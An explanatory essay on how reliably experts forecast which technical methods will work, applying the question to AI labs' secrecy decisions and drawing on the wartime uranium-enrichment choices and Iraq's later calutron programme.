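# How well experts predict which technical approaches will work, and what that means for AI secrecy

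## What does a secrecy decision have to predict?

Technological secrecy means keeping a technical method from outsiders. Companies hold methods as trade secrets, and governments classify research that they think an enemy could use. In artificial intelligence, these methods are ways of designing, training and running models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that companies increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons, and adds that governments and developers may need to restrict publication to prevent misuse. Anyone who withholds a method is predicting that it is worth withholding, often before the evidence is available.

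Suppose a laboratory has a new training method. In experiments on small models, it reaches the usual quality with half the computing power. The team can publish the method and gain credit, scrutiny and other people's improvements, or keep it secret and gain a lead. Either choice implicitly commits the laboratory to four predictions.

A decision to keep a method secret rests partly on a prediction that it will work at full scale. Full training runs are expensive, so the team has to extrapolate from small experiments, and a gain can shrink or vanish at larger scale. Even established techniques may help only under certain conditions. For example, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, says that "mixture-of-experts" designs, which send each piece of input through only part of the network, give better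 quality for the same computing power "in some regimes".

The team must also judge how much the method will matter, for good or harm. Barnett and Scher suggest ranking AI secrets by compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the computing power needed for a given result. The laboratory's method would have a multiplier of two. The multiplier doesn't measure harm, so a technique that improves medical reasoning could have the same multiplier as one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use these two examples to explain why some methods are worse to spread than others. They also suggest watching cheap techniques that developers apply after training, because a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. A group without the chips, data and engineers to carry out a costly training recipe would have little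 direct use for it, though they could sell it.

A laboratory also has to predict independent rediscovery, in which other people find the method through their own work, without a leak or theft. It has to guess how many rivals are pursuing similar ideas, because rivals don't publicize this. Its own products may help them. According to Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, the cost of reproducing a frontier AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

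Finally, a method that nobody else finds can still lose its value when something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the laboratory's twofold saving equals about eight months of the field's average progress. The lead could disappear within a year if later improvements replace the method, but it would last longer if they can be combined with it.

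### Algorithmic insights

The RAND team calls what the laboratory is guarding an algorithmic insight, meaning a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers three stages of a model's life. Insights from before and during training include new architectures. An architecture is the overall design of a neural network (a program that learns from examples) and determines how information flows through it. The transformer, which today's language models use, is the standard example. Insights applied after training include methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model. Insights applied when the model is in use make it faster or cheaper to run. The definition excludes trained models, raw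 datasets, chips and general knowledge that is already public.

By this definition, an insight already works, so a laboratory with a promising result on small models does not yet know whether it has one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, the number of staff who need access to it, the medium it lives in (code, documents or someone's memory), and its observability. They add two that affect its value to a thief, its shelf life and its transferability, meaning how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. They leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection.

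Observability is how well outsiders can infer the insight from the system's behaviour. A subtle training trick may not show in that behaviour. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, was easy to notice and copy once such models were on sale. Architectures fall in between, because outsiders can partly infer them from benchmark results, outputs and response times.

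Shelf life is how long a withheld method keeps its value. It ends when others find the method or something better replaces it, whichever happens first, so estimating it combines two of the laboratory's predictions. The RAND team gives a range of weeks to years.

A valuable insight can still be easy to leak. Participants in the RAND team's workshop thought the transformer's central idea was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call. Something similar happened to OpenAI in September 2026, when *The Information* reported, before the release of the Astra model, that part of it used "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, in which information passes through the same layers of the network several times (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details about the architecture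 later. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Rivals learned no working details from the report, but they did learn that a leading laboratory thought the approach good enough for its flagship model, which is much of what a team wants to know when it is hesitating over an expensive experiment.

### Misses and false alarms

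A laboratory that judges a method can go wrong in two ways.

| | The method turns out to matter | The method turns out not to matter |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory thinks it important and withholds it | Correct withholding | False alarm |
| The laboratory thinks it unimportant and publishes or neglects it | Miss | Correct release |

The field as a whole plausibly failed to predict that the looped transformer would work well. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reviews the research on it, and 华尔街见闻's introduction to that article for Chinese readers, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, traces the idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model with public weights. The idea was public for eight years before reports placed it in a leading model. This remains uncertain as an example of a missed prediction,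 because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's strength comes from looping. Pachocki has played down the change, saying that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The nearest well-known case of a false alarm concerns a trained model rather than a method. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Larger models of the same type became very important, so the alarm was false only about the harm GPT-2 itself would do.

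The table simplifies real decisions, which may not reflect a prediction about the particular method. Researchers often publish work they believe is important because publication earns them credit, and a company may keep everything secret by default. Counting a case as a miss or a false alarm therefore requires some evidence of what people believed when they decided.

### A decision from December 2026

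Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a real choice of this kind in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It concerned cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages private and prove who sent them. Most such codes rest on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

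Anthropic had already published a different result, on theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms meant to resist future quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that these weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to stop using the algorithms. Outsiders can check that judgement, but not the one about the withheld findings, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected codes or made clear whether the findings weaken them or break them completely.

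Officials have struggled to describe the harm, too. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the agency alone described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

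The experts disagree less about whether others will rediscover the findings than about whether to disclose them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wants disclosure because he expects other researchers to reproduce the findings soon with other AI systems, and thinks someone may already have done so. Nick Sullivan, who worked on cryptographic systems at Apple and Cloudflare, accepts that there are signs others could reproduce them, but argues that temporary secrecy gives defenders time. Both views come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026) summarises in Chinese. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which supports Schneier's forecast. Sullivan's argument still holds if the delay is long enough to be useful.

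The cryptographers can judge how long their secret must last more easily than the laboratory with the training method can. Their secret has to last only until users replace the vulnerable codes, whereas a training method has no such end date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own codes in the first half of 2027, but everyone else may take longer.

### How to score a prediction

The percentage of answers an expert gets right can make them look more skilled than they are, so it needs to be compared with chance. Someone who guesses the winner among four competing approaches will be right a quarter of the time, so 50 per cent correct is a decent result, but on yes-or-no questions with even odds it is no better than guessing.

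Chance performance also depends on the base rate, the share of methods of a given kind that turn out to matter. If, for illustration, 5 in every 100 new training methods matter, a reviewer who clears every method as unimportant is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all five.

Experts who give probabilities can be tested more precisely. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone won't help the laboratory much, though. A reviewer who gives each of the 100 methods a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the laboratory which five to keep secret.

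The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The reviewer who always answers 5 per cent scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 0.048, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge beyond the base rate. A colleague who gives 60 per cent to the five methods that matter and 2 per cent to the rest scores about 0.008.

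Secrecy decisions rarely include an estimate of how likely a method is to work. Secrecy can also make a method less likely to succeed, because fewer people are allowed to test or improve it.

Predicting how fast a field will move is different from predicting which approach will win, and an expert who is good at one may not be good at the other. The halving of computing costs every eight months describes a field's pace. A forecaster could extend that trend for years without knowing which technique will supply the next halving, because the trend averages over many methods, including some that fail. Picking the winning approach is a bet on a single case, and a researcher can back the right architecture but be a decade early. Whether the laboratory's method will work and matter is mostly a question about which approach wins, while how soon something better will replace it is mostly a question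 about pace. Rediscovery involves both, since rivals have to be looking in the right direction and moving quickly.

### Why the historical record misleads

Much of the evidence on these forecasts comes from older secrets. The main examples are codes and uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction, for use in reactors or bombs. Engineers have tried several physically different methods, and states have kept the details secret since the Second World War.

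People retell stories about experts who dismissed an idea that later worked, but not about the many experts who rightly dismissed a bad one. We therefore can't tell from these stories how often experts are wrong. Ten famous misses would be an error rate of 10 per cent if experts had dismissed a hundred methods, but 0.1 per cent if they had dismissed ten thousand.

Secrecy skews the sample further. Misses tend to become public because somebody eventually uses the neglected method and succeeds, while false alarms can stay in closed archives or on company servers, and their owners have little reason to announce them. Some government records on enrichment and codebreaking are still classified, so even the cases historians know best may be incomplete. A simple count of known cases will therefore tend to overstate misses relative to false alarms.

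AI companies are now adding to the gap. Barnett and Scher think that the companies are best placed to work out which of their secrets matter most, but that outsiders may have better incentives to answer without bias. Outsiders have little information, though. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries along with the methods, so nobody else can calculate how many weeks or months apart the discoveries were. That number could help the next laboratory that has to guess how long a secret will last.

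## How well did wartime scientists predict which way of enriching uranium would work?

The American project to build an atomic bomb is a good test of expert prediction because its leaders wrote down their forecasts before they knew the answers, and the government has since declassified many of them. Their hardest problem was enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and weighs only slightly more, so every method of separating the two had to rely on the difference in weight.

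The scientists had four main approaches to enriching uranium. In gaseous diffusion, a gas containing uranium passes through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier form gathers towards the outside. The electromagnetic method uses magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more sharply. In liquid thermal diffusion, one side of a liquid is kept hotter than the other, and the lighter form drifts towards the hot side. The scientists could also avoid enrichment by making a different bomb material, plutonium, in a nuclear reactor, which they called a pile. The pile competed with the enrichment methods for money and staff.

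### The forecast of November 1941

A month before the United States entered the war, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported to the president of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) on the prospects for a uranium bomb. Its ten members believed that engineers could separate enough uranium-235. At least two methods, the centrifuge and diffusion through porous barriers, seemed "definitely adequate". The committee added that other methods might prove better in the end but were further from the engineering stage.

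The prediction was right about the physics, since both methods have enriched uranium on a large scale, but only half right about the war, because the centrifuge contributed nothing to the wartime bombs. The committee didn't name the electromagnetic method, which did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, even though its main champion, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, signed the report. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, Smyth recalls asking at an earlier meeting whether the method could work on a large scale. His colleagues said that someone had looked into it and that they considered it impossible. When Smyth and Lawrence met by chance in October 1941, they discussed the idea and agreed that it might work.

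British scientists had already disagreed with the Americans about the centrifuge. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the British report of July 1941 preferred gaseous diffusion and doubted the centrifuge because it needed precision machinery that existed only in laboratories. Compton's committee thought the centrifuge was practical and further advanced. American funding matched that view, with nearly four times as much allocated to the centrifuge as to gaseous diffusion in 1941 (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*).

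The committee predicted the timing more accurately. It expected bombs "within three or four years" if the country made every possible effort, which meant between November 1944 and November 1945. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The committee's cost estimate was much too low. It expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and everything else about $30 million, while warning that these were "only the roughest estimates". Thirteen months later Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, put the gaseous diffusion plant alone at $150 million and the whole programme at about $400 million. The programme eventually cost more than $2 billion. That total exaggerates the error because it includes the plutonium works and other things that Compton's committee wasn't costing. The $150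 million is a fair comparison, and it was already 50% above the committee's upper limit. The accurate date and the inaccurate cost are probably connected, since the government kept to the schedule by paying for several methods at once.

### Why the committee of May 1942 backed every method

By early 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, were steering the programme. They needed to know which method to build, but their advisers couldn't tell them. In January the programme's leaders had estimated when each method would deliver, but Smyth calls those forecasts "no more than guesses", because nobody had yet seriously worked out how to design a production plant from the laboratory data.

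The ranking of the methods was already changing. The centrifuge and gaseous diffusion teams at Columbia University had run into serious engineering problems, while Lawrence was producing enriched samples at Berkeley. On 9 March Bush told President Roosevelt that Lawrence's work might offer a shortcut and that a bomb was possible in 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*.

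In a letter to Bush on 14 May, Conant argued for backing all five methods that looked about equally promising: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and two kinds of pile. Unforeseen delays might make some of them six months or a year slower than others, so anyone who dropped a few at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Conant also feared that Germany was up to a year ahead, and thought a delay of three months might be fatal. Choosing a slower method might cause a delay at least twice that long.

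On 23 May Conant met the heads of the research programmes, who recommended pushing all four methods (counting the piles as one) as fast as possible, through pilot plants and into planning for full production. No method was clearly ahead, and they had plenty of money. Conant also wanted to prevent complaints from scientists whose methods were dropped. In correspondence with Bush cited in Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, he wrote that unless he gave "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions", some disappointed scientists might take their case to the country's leading physicists, or even to the public.

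The recommendation was conditional. Conant told a journalist in 1965 that the group had written "if" the urgency justified an all-out effort, which left that judgement to the President (Groueff (1965), in *Interview with Dr. James Conant*). He remembered almost nothing else about the meeting. The participants had informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, perhaps by that January. Conant looked at the July date in the document and said it "was wrong by a year".

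The same uncertainty led Bush and Conant to tell the government's senior war leaders in June that if a highly competent group thought four separate methods could work, the enemy could certainly succeed independently with enough time. Their reasoning made sense, because a goal that can be reached in four ways is hard to keep from a determined rival, but it didn't show how long the rival would take. In December Bush still thought the Germans might be six months or a year ahead, though he admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

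### Berkeley's lead and the decisions of November 1942

The electromagnetic method was ahead by September 1942, mainly because Lawrence's team could enrich small samples. The gaseous diffusion group had still produced no uranium-235 by November and didn't know whether anyone could make enough reliable barrier material before the war ended. The programme's executive committee visited Berkeley on 13 September and recommended building both an electromagnetic pilot plant and a large section of a full-scale one. According to Atomic Archive's *Isotope Separation Methods*, its members considered relying on Lawrence's method alone, but Conant talked them out of it.

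On 12 November the Military Policy Committee, the small group that now oversaw the project, followed the advice of Conant and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, and dropped the plan for a centrifuge plant. It decided to take gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the pile straight to full scale without the usual pilot plants. The executive committee agreed two days later, and ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic plant and the first pile but above a second pile (Atomic Archive's *Time for Decisions*).

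That ranking was in dispute within weeks. On 18 November Groves appointed a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had signed the Academy report a year earlier. The committee toured the laboratories and ranked gaseous diffusion first. Its members doubted that Lawrence's electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter in the war, and suggested only a small plant to make samples quickly. Conant disagreed, arguing that the gaseous diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until all of it was running, while Lawrence's machines might produce enough for a bomb in 1944. A compromise on 10 December called for an electromagnetic plant of intermediate size, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. Work on the pile was to go forward "full blast", according to the minutes Groves signed that day (*Military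 Policy Committee Meeting*, 1942).

Lewis and Conant had access to much the same evidence in the same month but ranked the two methods in opposite orders. Each was partly right. Lawrence's plant enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but not by 1944 and only with help from the other methods.

Bush admitted in his 15 December report to the government's leaders that three methods were still in the running, and that he didn't think it safe to drop another. In June he and his colleagues had hoped to go from four methods to one, or at most two, within six months. He saw an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance before or during the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. Bush's forecast was much better than the May forecast of six bombs by July 1944, mostly because it spread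 the odds over a range of dates.

### How the centrifuge dropped out

Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia was the country's leading expert on centrifuges, and he had used them to separate forms of chlorine before the war. He knew his machines vibrated badly at certain speeds, but in 1941 most scientists didn't think this was a very serious problem.

By the autumn of 1942 the centrifuge's problems looked very serious. Beams's experimental machine was achieving only about 60 per cent of the separation that theory predicted, so a plant would need far more machines than its planners had assumed. Parts kept failing in the full-scale model that Westinghouse had built. In late October Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was the "weakest horse".

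*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, by the economist Scherer (2011), specifies that the Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge production plant in November 1942. Atomic Archive's statement that the committee "cancelled" the centrifuge that month is therefore right about the plant, but a small research effort continued. According to the Department of Energy, the committee approved this limited research, and Groves ended it on 19 January 1944. Bush's report a month after the committee's decision also describes a cut to "limited scientific research". The centrifuge's supporters kept trying to bring it back, which may be why its end is hard to date.

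The centrifuge research went better than its reputation suggests. The physicist Cameron Reed studied the project's documents and found that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot units had come near the enrichment that theory predicted (Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*). Plans for production plants also existed. So the shortfall that had counted heavily against the centrifuge in 1942 had largely disappeared by the time Groves ended the work.

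Measured separation can't have been the whole reason for the choice in 1942 either. The committee dropped the centrifuge, which was reaching 60 per cent of its predicted performance, and kept gaseous diffusion, which hadn't separated anything yet. Its members were judging what engineers could build and keep running, and they thought a machine that broke apart from vibration was a worse prospect than a barrier nobody had managed to make. That judgement was defensible, but it was also a guess about which of the two engineering problems would be solved first.

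It is still unclear whether the centrifuge could have worked during the war. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes the technology that the United States abandoned as "still-immature". In a later article, which Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argues that the changes that eventually made centrifuges reliable used engineering ideas that were mostly about forty years old by the time of the war, so the obstacle was a preliminary design that nobody had developed fully. This fits with Reed's findings if the pilot units separated uranium well but weren't yet reliable enough to run for long periods. It doesn't show that a plant would have been ready by 1945, because finding the right old ideas to combine under a deadline is much harder than identifying them afterwards.

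Wellerstein points out that the project tried many methods but usually left each to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist, so if that scientist took the wrong approach, the method failed. The point is good, but he overstates it for the centrifuge. Columbia had its own centrifuge group, which later moved to a Standard Oil laboratory, and Westinghouse built the machines, but none of them found the solution.

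The centrifuge counts as a miss, since at least twenty countries have gone on to build or acquire the technology.

### The method the project left out

The physicist Philip Abelson began his experiments on liquid thermal diffusion in 1940, while the government's uranium committee followed his work, and moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. Roosevelt wanted the bomb to be an army project and had ordered officials to keep the navy out of deliberations about it. By the first half of 1942 Abelson had lost all contact with the main programme, according to the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research*.

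Bush and Conant saw reports on Abelson's work that summer. They concluded that it would take too long to make a major contribution, especially as the electromagnetic and pile projects were going well. A review in early 1943 favoured expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, which scientists understood better in theory. Abelson carried on with navy money and began building a plant in Philadelphia in January 1944.

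That spring the main project was in crisis. Gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic plant were both behind schedule, and neither was enriching uranium well enough. Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bombs, was also discovering that its simplest design wouldn't work with plutonium. As Lenfle describes it, the project had no usable design for a plutonium bomb and not enough enriched uranium for the design that was usable.

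In late April Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves suggesting a closer look at Abelson's method. Groves wasn't up to date on the navy's progress, and news of it had reached Los Alamos indirectly. Abelson recalled being told to bring a summary of his results to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight one evening. There he met William "Deak" Parsons, who then went to Los Alamos (Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*).

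Oppenheimer proposed using thermal diffusion to support the other methods, not replace them. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but feeding the slightly enriched product into the other plants would make further enrichment easier. Groves saw the value of this at once. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* notes that the method needed steam, and the power station for the gaseous diffusion plant happened to be almost finished. Groves gave the contractor ninety days to build a thermal diffusion plant beside the power station, and it was producing by early 1945.

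At first the managers sent the product of thermal diffusion straight to the electromagnetic plant, along with the output of gaseous diffusion once that began to arrive in January 1945. They then worked out that it was best to run all three in series, with thermal diffusion starting the enrichment, gaseous diffusion continuing it and the electromagnetic plant finishing it. By April they had confirmed that this would work. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013) credits thermal diffusion with shortening the war by about three weeks. That figure assumes that the bombs decided when Japan surrendered, which historians dispute, but Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route.

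Bush and Conant were right in 1942 that thermal diffusion couldn't replace the other methods. But they mistakenly considered only which method would work best, and even a correct prediction of that wouldn't have shown them that thermal diffusion, the slowest, would help the others.

### Bad forecasts or a sensible bet?

| Method | Prediction | Decision | Result by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | "Definitely adequate" in 1941; behind the electromagnetic method in autumn 1942; best overall chance of success, according to Lewis's committee | Full-scale plant, late 1942 | Late, but became the middle stage of enrichment |
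| Centrifuge | "Definitely adequate" in 1941; "weakest horse" by October 1942 | Production plant cancelled in November 1942; research ended in January 1944 | Contributed nothing to the wartime bombs |
| Electromagnetic | "Considered impossible" on a large scale in 1941; favourite by September 1942; doubted by Lewis's committee | Intermediate-sized plant, December 1942 | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
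| Liquid thermal diffusion | Too slow to make a major contribution, 1942 | Left to the navy; plant ordered in 1944 | Became the first stage of enrichment |

The table can be read as a record of bad prediction. Experts changed their minds about every method, and Scherer notes that the ranking shifted several times between 1940 and 1943. The early favourite produced nothing for the war, and two methods that experts had dismissed became part of the production line. The scientists did little better than chance at picking winners, although four methods are too few to measure their skill with confidence.

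The scientists were much better at judging how little they knew than at predicting which method would work. In May 1942 Conant estimated that the methods were about equally likely to succeed. He did not pick a winner, but his estimate was an honest description of the evidence, and he acted on it. On this reading, the important decision was to fund the rival methods in parallel, and it was a good one.

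Economists later worked out when this strategy is worthwhile. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), written for the US Air Force's research programme at RAND, recommends it when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Scherer describes an example of Nelson's in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

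With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the expected time to about 51 months. A third cuts the expected time to about 46 months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million, which is worth it if each month of delay costs $1 million.

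Scherer objects that Nelson compared only strategies that start every prototype at once. If the air force builds up to three prototypes one after another, stopping when it finds a good design, the expected cost is only about $80 million, but the expected time rises to nearly 66 months. Parallel funding mainly saves time, which the project needed most in 1942, when Conant thought three months might decide the war.

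Nelson advised building several cheap prototypes and then choosing among them. Groves and Bush went further, skipping the pilot plants and building full-scale plants for three routes because they couldn't wait to find out which was best. This was extremely expensive, and only a wartime government with a nearly unlimited budget would have done it. But because they built all three, no single ranking decided which plant the country would have, so poor forecasts did little damage.

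The project funded several methods in parallel, but not all of them, so some of its bad forecasts still mattered. Conant supported a method until it "clearly became inferior", in Hershberg's words, which meant someone had to predict which methods were inferior. The centrifuge was judged inferior in 1942, but came close to its predicted performance just over a year later. Thermal diffusion was also judged inferior, and was available in 1944 only because the navy, which the President had shut out of the project, had kept funding it.

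## What happened to enrichment methods that experts judged obsolete or uneconomic?

After World War II the United States relied on gaseous diffusion to enrich uranium and had little use for the other methods. The government still had to decide how carefully to guard them. That required predicting whether anyone would ever want to use them, because publishing a method does no harm if nobody does.

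### How the electromagnetic method became public

The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed nearly 25,000 people at its peak in 1945. Afterwards the government stopped making bomb material with the plant's machines, known as calutrons, because they were slow, expensive and needed enormous amounts of electricity. It kept a few to purify materials for medicine and research. Albright and Hibbs (1991) write in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* that American officials concluded calutrons were a dead end and saw little reason to keep them secret.

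The government released the method in stages, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present*. In 1946 it released the general physics. In 1952 it let scientists publish designs and operating results for a single machine, provided they didn't identify it as part of the production plant. In 1956 it released the theory, engineering design, capacity and performance of whole plants.

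These releases followed a general policy that went back to November 1945, when General Groves asked for advice on what to declassify. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the seven scientists on the committee that advised him, including Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the calutron, doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term. They accepted that tight secrecy might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, judged doubtful cases by whether releasing the information would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. A 1954 law made release easier still by allowing it unless it posed an "undue risk".

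The decision to publish was reasonable by the standards of the time. The most important potential enemy, the Soviet Union, had tested its own bomb in 1949 and had little to gain from a slow method that the Americans had abandoned. A Dutch team had also built a small electromagnetic separator by 1953, so secrecy wasn't keeping other scientists from the basic technique.

But the test left out countries that had no bomb and would accept a slow, wasteful way of getting one. A. E. Cameron, an Oak Ridge chemist, did consider them in a secret 1961 report on how to detect hidden enrichment plants. He wrote that the electromagnetic method was "not appealing enough to be seriously considered" as a way of making much uranium for weapons (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). Scientists at Los Alamos were more cautious in 1982. They suggested that the method might attract a country with plenty of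 money, spare electricity and a large workforce, and listed 20 countries that had done research on it. Iraq fit their description quite well but wasn't on the list.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

In the spring of 1991, after the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer defected and told American officials about a large calutron programme. They may have had an inconclusive hint the previous December, from particles on the clothes or bodies of hostages whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites. In June, United Nations inspectors looking for the machines filmed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a military site, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programmes. The most advanced was the electromagnetic one, which used the calutrons.

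Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq had spent the equivalent of $5 billion to $10 billion since 1981 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They thought the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, though it had made very little by then. Albright and Hibbs complained that American officials were leaking inflated figures, and the inspectors' best estimate was a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium at most. Still, the method was good enough that only the war seems to have stopped it.

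The old forecast had done harm by putting the method into print and by persuading people to stop looking for it. According to an account published by the Middle East Policy Council, neither Washington nor Moscow had believed that any country would choose an "obsolete" technology. Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would easily notice a plant that was so large and used so much electricity. The United States controlled exports of parts for centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, but not of parts made specifically for calutrons. In 1990 American customs officials cleared, without any review, a shipment to Iraq of power equipment that might have suited a calutron. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* (1991) argued that American intelligence may have seen the activity but not recognised it.

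The physicist Andre Gsponer doesn't believe that the discovery surprised Western governments. In 1979 he was working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, when an Iraqi engineer came to ask a colleague how one of its large magnets was built. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium electromagnetically. The next year he wrote a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warning about the method and naming Iraq. He tells the story in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a collection by Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), and argues that since he had worked it out, Western intelligence agencies must have known too. The collection also suggests that Western governments tolerated the programme because it was useful to their foreign policy.

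Gsponer's excellent forecast shows that someone with the right knowledge could have guessed what Iraq was doing, but it isn't good evidence that the agencies did. They would have had to pick out one visit to an open laboratory from many, and even the physicist who answered the engineer's questions didn't think the visit was significant. Cameron's dismissal of the method is a simpler explanation for the agencies' silence, although it doesn't rule out that some officials knew.

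The visit casts doubt on Iraq's account. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the weapons programme, told inspectors that Iraq turned to secret enrichment because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but Iraq was apparently interested in calutrons two years before the bombing.

It is hard to tell how much the American releases helped Iraq. The *Los Angeles Times* article claimed that Iraq had chosen the method with the fullest published description. Consistent with that claim, Iraq got further with calutrons than with centrifuges, even though inspectors later found that it had obtained sophisticated European centrifuge technology. However, an enrichment expert told Albright and Hibbs that a "fair amount of art" in running calutrons had never been published and would have to be learned by experience. Iraq also had the open literature on particle accelerators, whose development had improved many of the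 relevant techniques since 1945. Secrecy would probably have slowed Iraq down, but it seems unlikely to have stopped a programme of that size.

### How the centrifuge came back

The Atomic Energy Commission made a different mistake with the centrifuge, which the wartime project had dropped. On 5 November 1954 a committee appointed by its general manager recommended a programme to solve the machine's main technical problems. Staff asked four companies to bid for a prototype, but then broke off negotiations and limited the work to a modest research programme at the University of Virginia, where Jesse Beams had built his wartime machines. *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), a secret Commission staff paper, explains that staff did this because the country didn't need another enrichment plant, the centrifuge looked too expensive to compete with gaseous diffusion, and money was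 short.

American officials, meanwhile, treated the centrifuge as a danger. Brazil wanted to buy three small machines from a firm in West Germany, which the wartime allies still occupied. The American high commissioner there was James Conant, who in 1942 had advised dropping the centrifuge plant. He reported the request to Washington, and the State Department decided the sale was "contrary to U.S. interests". On 9 November, four days after the committee reported, the occupation authorities voted to block it.

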